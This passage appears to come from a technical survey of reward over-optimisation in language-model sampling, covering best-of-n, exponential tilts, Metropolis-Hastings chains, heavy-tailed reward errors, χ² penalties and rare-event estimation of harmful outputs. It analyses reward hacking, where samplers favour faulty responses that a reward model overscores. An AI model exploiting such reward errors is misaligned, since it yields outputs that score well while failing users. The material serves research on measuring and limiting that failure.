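The approximation assumes that different responses have different rewards and that the rewards for a prompt form one or two Gaussian clusters. With two clusters, only the responses in the wider one count towards n. If that cluster holds a tenth of the responses, best-of-1,024 matches a σ/β of 2.4 instead of 3.1. The approximation also relies on a limit theorem for the maximum of many draws, which Faria and Smith found accurate from about n = 32. If the reward has a maximum that the base model can reach, best-of-n eventually stops changing as n grows, too.

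The protection comes from β, so any sampler with the same target has it, including weighted resampling. In the last column of the table, a chain that has converged at β = 0.2 produces unsafe responses 17 per cent of the time, and running it longer does not change that rate.

### Choosing the strength of the tilt

Zenn and Geiping's covariance formula implies that average quality rises with 1/β as long as quality and reward are positively correlated among the responses the target currently produces. Average quality is at a turning point when that covariance is zero. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the strength at which quality starts to fall.

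A theorem covering both best-of-n and exponential tilts shows that average quality changes direction at most once as n or the tilt strength increases. It can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or keep declining. Because this applies to exponential tilts, the tilted target can itself lie beyond the hacking threshold.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which appears to be too broad. Suppose a response is good if its reward is in the top 10 per cent but not the top 0.1 per cent, or in the top 0.001 per cent, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response 10 per cent of the time for n = 1, 91 per cent for n = 100, 10 per cent for n = 10,000 and almost always for n = 1,000,000, so the rate turns twice. For best-of-n and exponential tilts, the conclusion holds if quality, as a function of the reward, turns at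 most once. Without that assumption, a developer who finds one peak cannot be sure that it is the highest.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reward was misleading for just the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned tilt gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. In a second experiment, they used an established reward model to measure true quality and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in some runs with 25 per cent label noise. When over-optimisation occurred, tuning the tilt recovered the peak in true quality. When the small model's reward conflicted with true quality from the start, it was best not to tilt at all.

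Their tuning method needs true-quality scores for a calibration sample, perhaps from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response. Faria and Smith instead set β using the acceptance rate, which contains no information about true quality.

### When the KL penalty does not help

The KL penalty in the objective J is supposed to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the output close to the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

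For example, if the reward is true quality plus an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t², errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹² and average two million. Raising their probability to 10⁻⁵ adds about 20 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.00015 nats. Almost every response is the same as before, so the reward can be high and the divergence small while average quality barely changes.

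Such errors are even worse for an exponential tilt, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β and so no tilted target exists. Limits on response length make the average finite in practice, but one response can still dominate the target. For example, a faulty response might have a base probability of 10⁻¹² and score 50 above the average, while the other rewards have a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, the target gives that response almost all the probability.

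Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of quality. If quality and error are independent Gaussians with equal variances, half of every gain in reward is a gain in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded, average quality grows without limit as β goes to zero.

But independence is a strong assumption, and they show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In a version of their example adapted to tilting, quality is standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. However strong the tilt, average quality stays below 1, because the highest rewards go to mediocre responses with large errors.

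Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly Gaussian. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored only about 2.6 above the average and had a log-probability of about −1,340. The tilted target would give this sequence much probability only if β were about 0.002 or lower. These results are reassuring for the models tested, but the search covered a tiny part of the space of texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Gao and colleagues had still seen over-optimisation in their experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward errors depend on quality.

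### Accuracy on the base model's responses

Developers usually test a reward model on responses like those it was trained on. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how little this guarantees about other distributions. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward on responses from the base model. For a sampler with output distribution μ, the average error is at most

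ε√C, where C is the average of (μ(y)/p(y))² over responses from the base model

The coefficient C measures how well the base model covers the sampler's output. Huang and colleagues prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any method, there is a problem on which it does at least ε√C/4 worse than an alternative distribution with coverage coefficient at most C.

For a Gaussian tilt, √C equals exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is also roughly the number of fresh responses needed to sample from the target. If ε is 0.1σ, the error bound is 0.16σ at σ/β = 1 and 9σ at σ/β = 3, where the tilt raises the average reward by only 3σ. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but at σ/β = 3 the bound gives no useful guarantee for a reward model that looks accurate on ordinary responses.

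Huang and colleagues analyse best-of-n in the same way. One part of their error bound falls as the number of responses N grows, because good candidates become easier to find, but another part grows as ε√N. Since N sets both the computation and the strength of the optimisation, a developer cannot increase one without the other. They also cite an earlier result that in some cases no choice of β lets the exponentially tilted target reach the best achievable guarantee.

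Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which leads to the target

p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of a response now grows linearly with its reward, so extreme scores have much less influence. The largest weight is at most about R/β, where R is the maximum reward. With a suitable β, this target achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. On GSM8K, best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew, while a sampler for the new target levelled off.

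Metropolis-Hastings can't use this formula directly, because λ is inside the maximum and does not cancel from the acceptance ratio. Huang and colleagues estimate λ from a batch of responses and then use rejection sampling. A developer could also fix λ in advance and let β adjust. The target would then be proportional to p(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ), which an ordinary chain can sample.

### Can a chain that stops early be safer?

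If the target favours faulty responses, a chain that has not converged to it may not produce them. Talwar and colleagues make this kind of argument to explain why power sampling does not collapse to short answers. An artificial example shows when the argument works. Suppose the base model writes an ordinary response with reward 0 about 90 per cent of the time and a good one with reward 3 about 10 per cent of the time. Once in 10,000 draws, it writes a faulty response that the reward model scores at 12. With β = 1 and fresh candidates, the output changes as follows.

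| Steps | Good responses | Faulty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 66% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 59% |
| Target | 10% | 85% |

The chain's total variation distance from the target never rises as it runs, but its responses are best early in the run. If a sampler draws M responses from the language model p and returns one of them, the returned response falls in any set E with probability at most M p(E). A short run therefore cannot often return responses that are very rare under p.

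Weakening the tilt works less well in this example. At β = 2, the target contains 32 per cent good and 2.9 per cent faulty responses. Capping the reward at 3 and keeping β at 1 works better than either. The target then contains 69 per cent good and 0.07 per cent faulty responses, so the chain can run indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, but they warn that capping can discard real differences in value.

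Stopping early does not help against harms that the base model often produces. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of responses are unsafe, and the target at β = 1 reduces this to 0.55 per cent. If the opening determines whether a response is unsafe, and suffix resampling rewrites the opening in one step out of 100, 4.4 per cent of the output is still unsafe after 100 steps. Suffix resampling may also lose the protection against rare faults, because it builds responses in stages and the limit of M p(E) therefore no longer applies.

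An unconverged chain can therefore be safer than a converged one when the reward's faults are rare under the base model and the sampler is slow to reach them. To choose a stopping point, a developer would have to know whether both conditions hold for each prompt. Someone who knew that much about the faults could probably correct the reward.

### How close is close enough?

A total variation distance of 0.01 is a small error for common features of a response, such as its language or whether its answer is correct. But if the target gives a harmful event a probability of one in a million, a sampler within 0.01 of the target could produce that event 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 times too often. A sampler with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the target could do the same.

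The distance has to be below one in a million for this measure to guarantee at most twice the target's rate. An independence sampler whose largest weight is 148 needs about 2,000 steps to get that close, compared with 680 for a distance of 0.01. If the error falls only as t⁻², reaching one in a million takes 100 times as many steps as reaching 0.01.

A relative criterion, which limits the ratio between the sampler's and the target's probability for each event, suits rare harms better. Suppose that no response is more than B times as likely under the base model as under the target. After n steps from a draw of the base model, an independence sampler with largest weight W gives every event E a probability of at most

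π(E) × [1 + (B − 1)(1 − 1/W)ⁿ]

This follows from the earlier argument about the largest weight, because moves that leave π unchanged cannot raise the ratio of any event's probability to its target probability above B, the maximum at the start. With W = 148 and B = 1,000, after about 1,000 steps every event has at most twice its target probability, however rare it is.

Checking such a claim by experiment is much harder than running the steps. To be 95 per cent confident that an event occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer would need about three million independent runs in which it never occurs. Three million steps of one chain would not be enough.

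### Estimating rare events

These samplers can help measure such probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that events too rare to appear in testing will occur once enough people use a model. They tilt the model towards a rare event, sample with suffix resampling, and weight the results to recover the event's original probability.

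If an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, multiplying the probability of every response in which it occurs by a million makes it about as likely as not. Dividing the observed odds by a million then estimates the original odds. With 1,000 independent draws from the tilted distribution, this estimate has a standard error of about 6 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 250 million draws for the same precision.

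A chain would still have to reach the event first, and a tilt that favours only the event itself gives no guidance towards it. Dorman and colleagues therefore use features that vary by degrees, such as a text's reading difficulty. They combine samples from several strengths of tilt and estimate all the normalisers together. Their experiments use TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, from which they could generate millions of samples.

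For a reward-tilted target, one could add the same extra tilt to r/β and estimate π(E). That would measure the risk only for a converged chain, because a chain that stops after a fixed number of steps has a different, unknown distribution. For an independence sampler, it is more useful to estimate the base model's rate of E. Multiplying that rate by M gives an upper bound on the risk after M draws, whether or not the chain has converged.

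Such estimates need their own error measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies a related problem, the probability that a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular next token. These probabilities range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Methods that search over input text often find no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so they estimate the probability as zero, which is not evidence that the event is impossible.

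The paper's own estimator uses splitting, which breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ can be the product of six conditional probabilities of one tenth. At each stage, the method keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them, and varies the copies with Metropolis-Hastings steps on the model's internal activations.

To compare estimators, Parulekar and Liu score an estimate e of a true probability a by

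∫ (t − a)(t + c)⁻ˢ dt, with t running from a to e

The small constant c keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, and s sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With c negligible and s = 0, the score is half the squared error, and the penalty for a tenfold overestimate is 100 times the penalty for a tenfold underestimate. At s = 1.5 the two penalties are equal, and at s = 2 the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large.

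Which method performs best depends on s. When s gives underestimates and overestimates about equal weight, splitting beat the strongest existing method on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates get much more weight, the existing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants an upper limit on harm, such as M p(E), has reason to prefer a method that errs in that direction.
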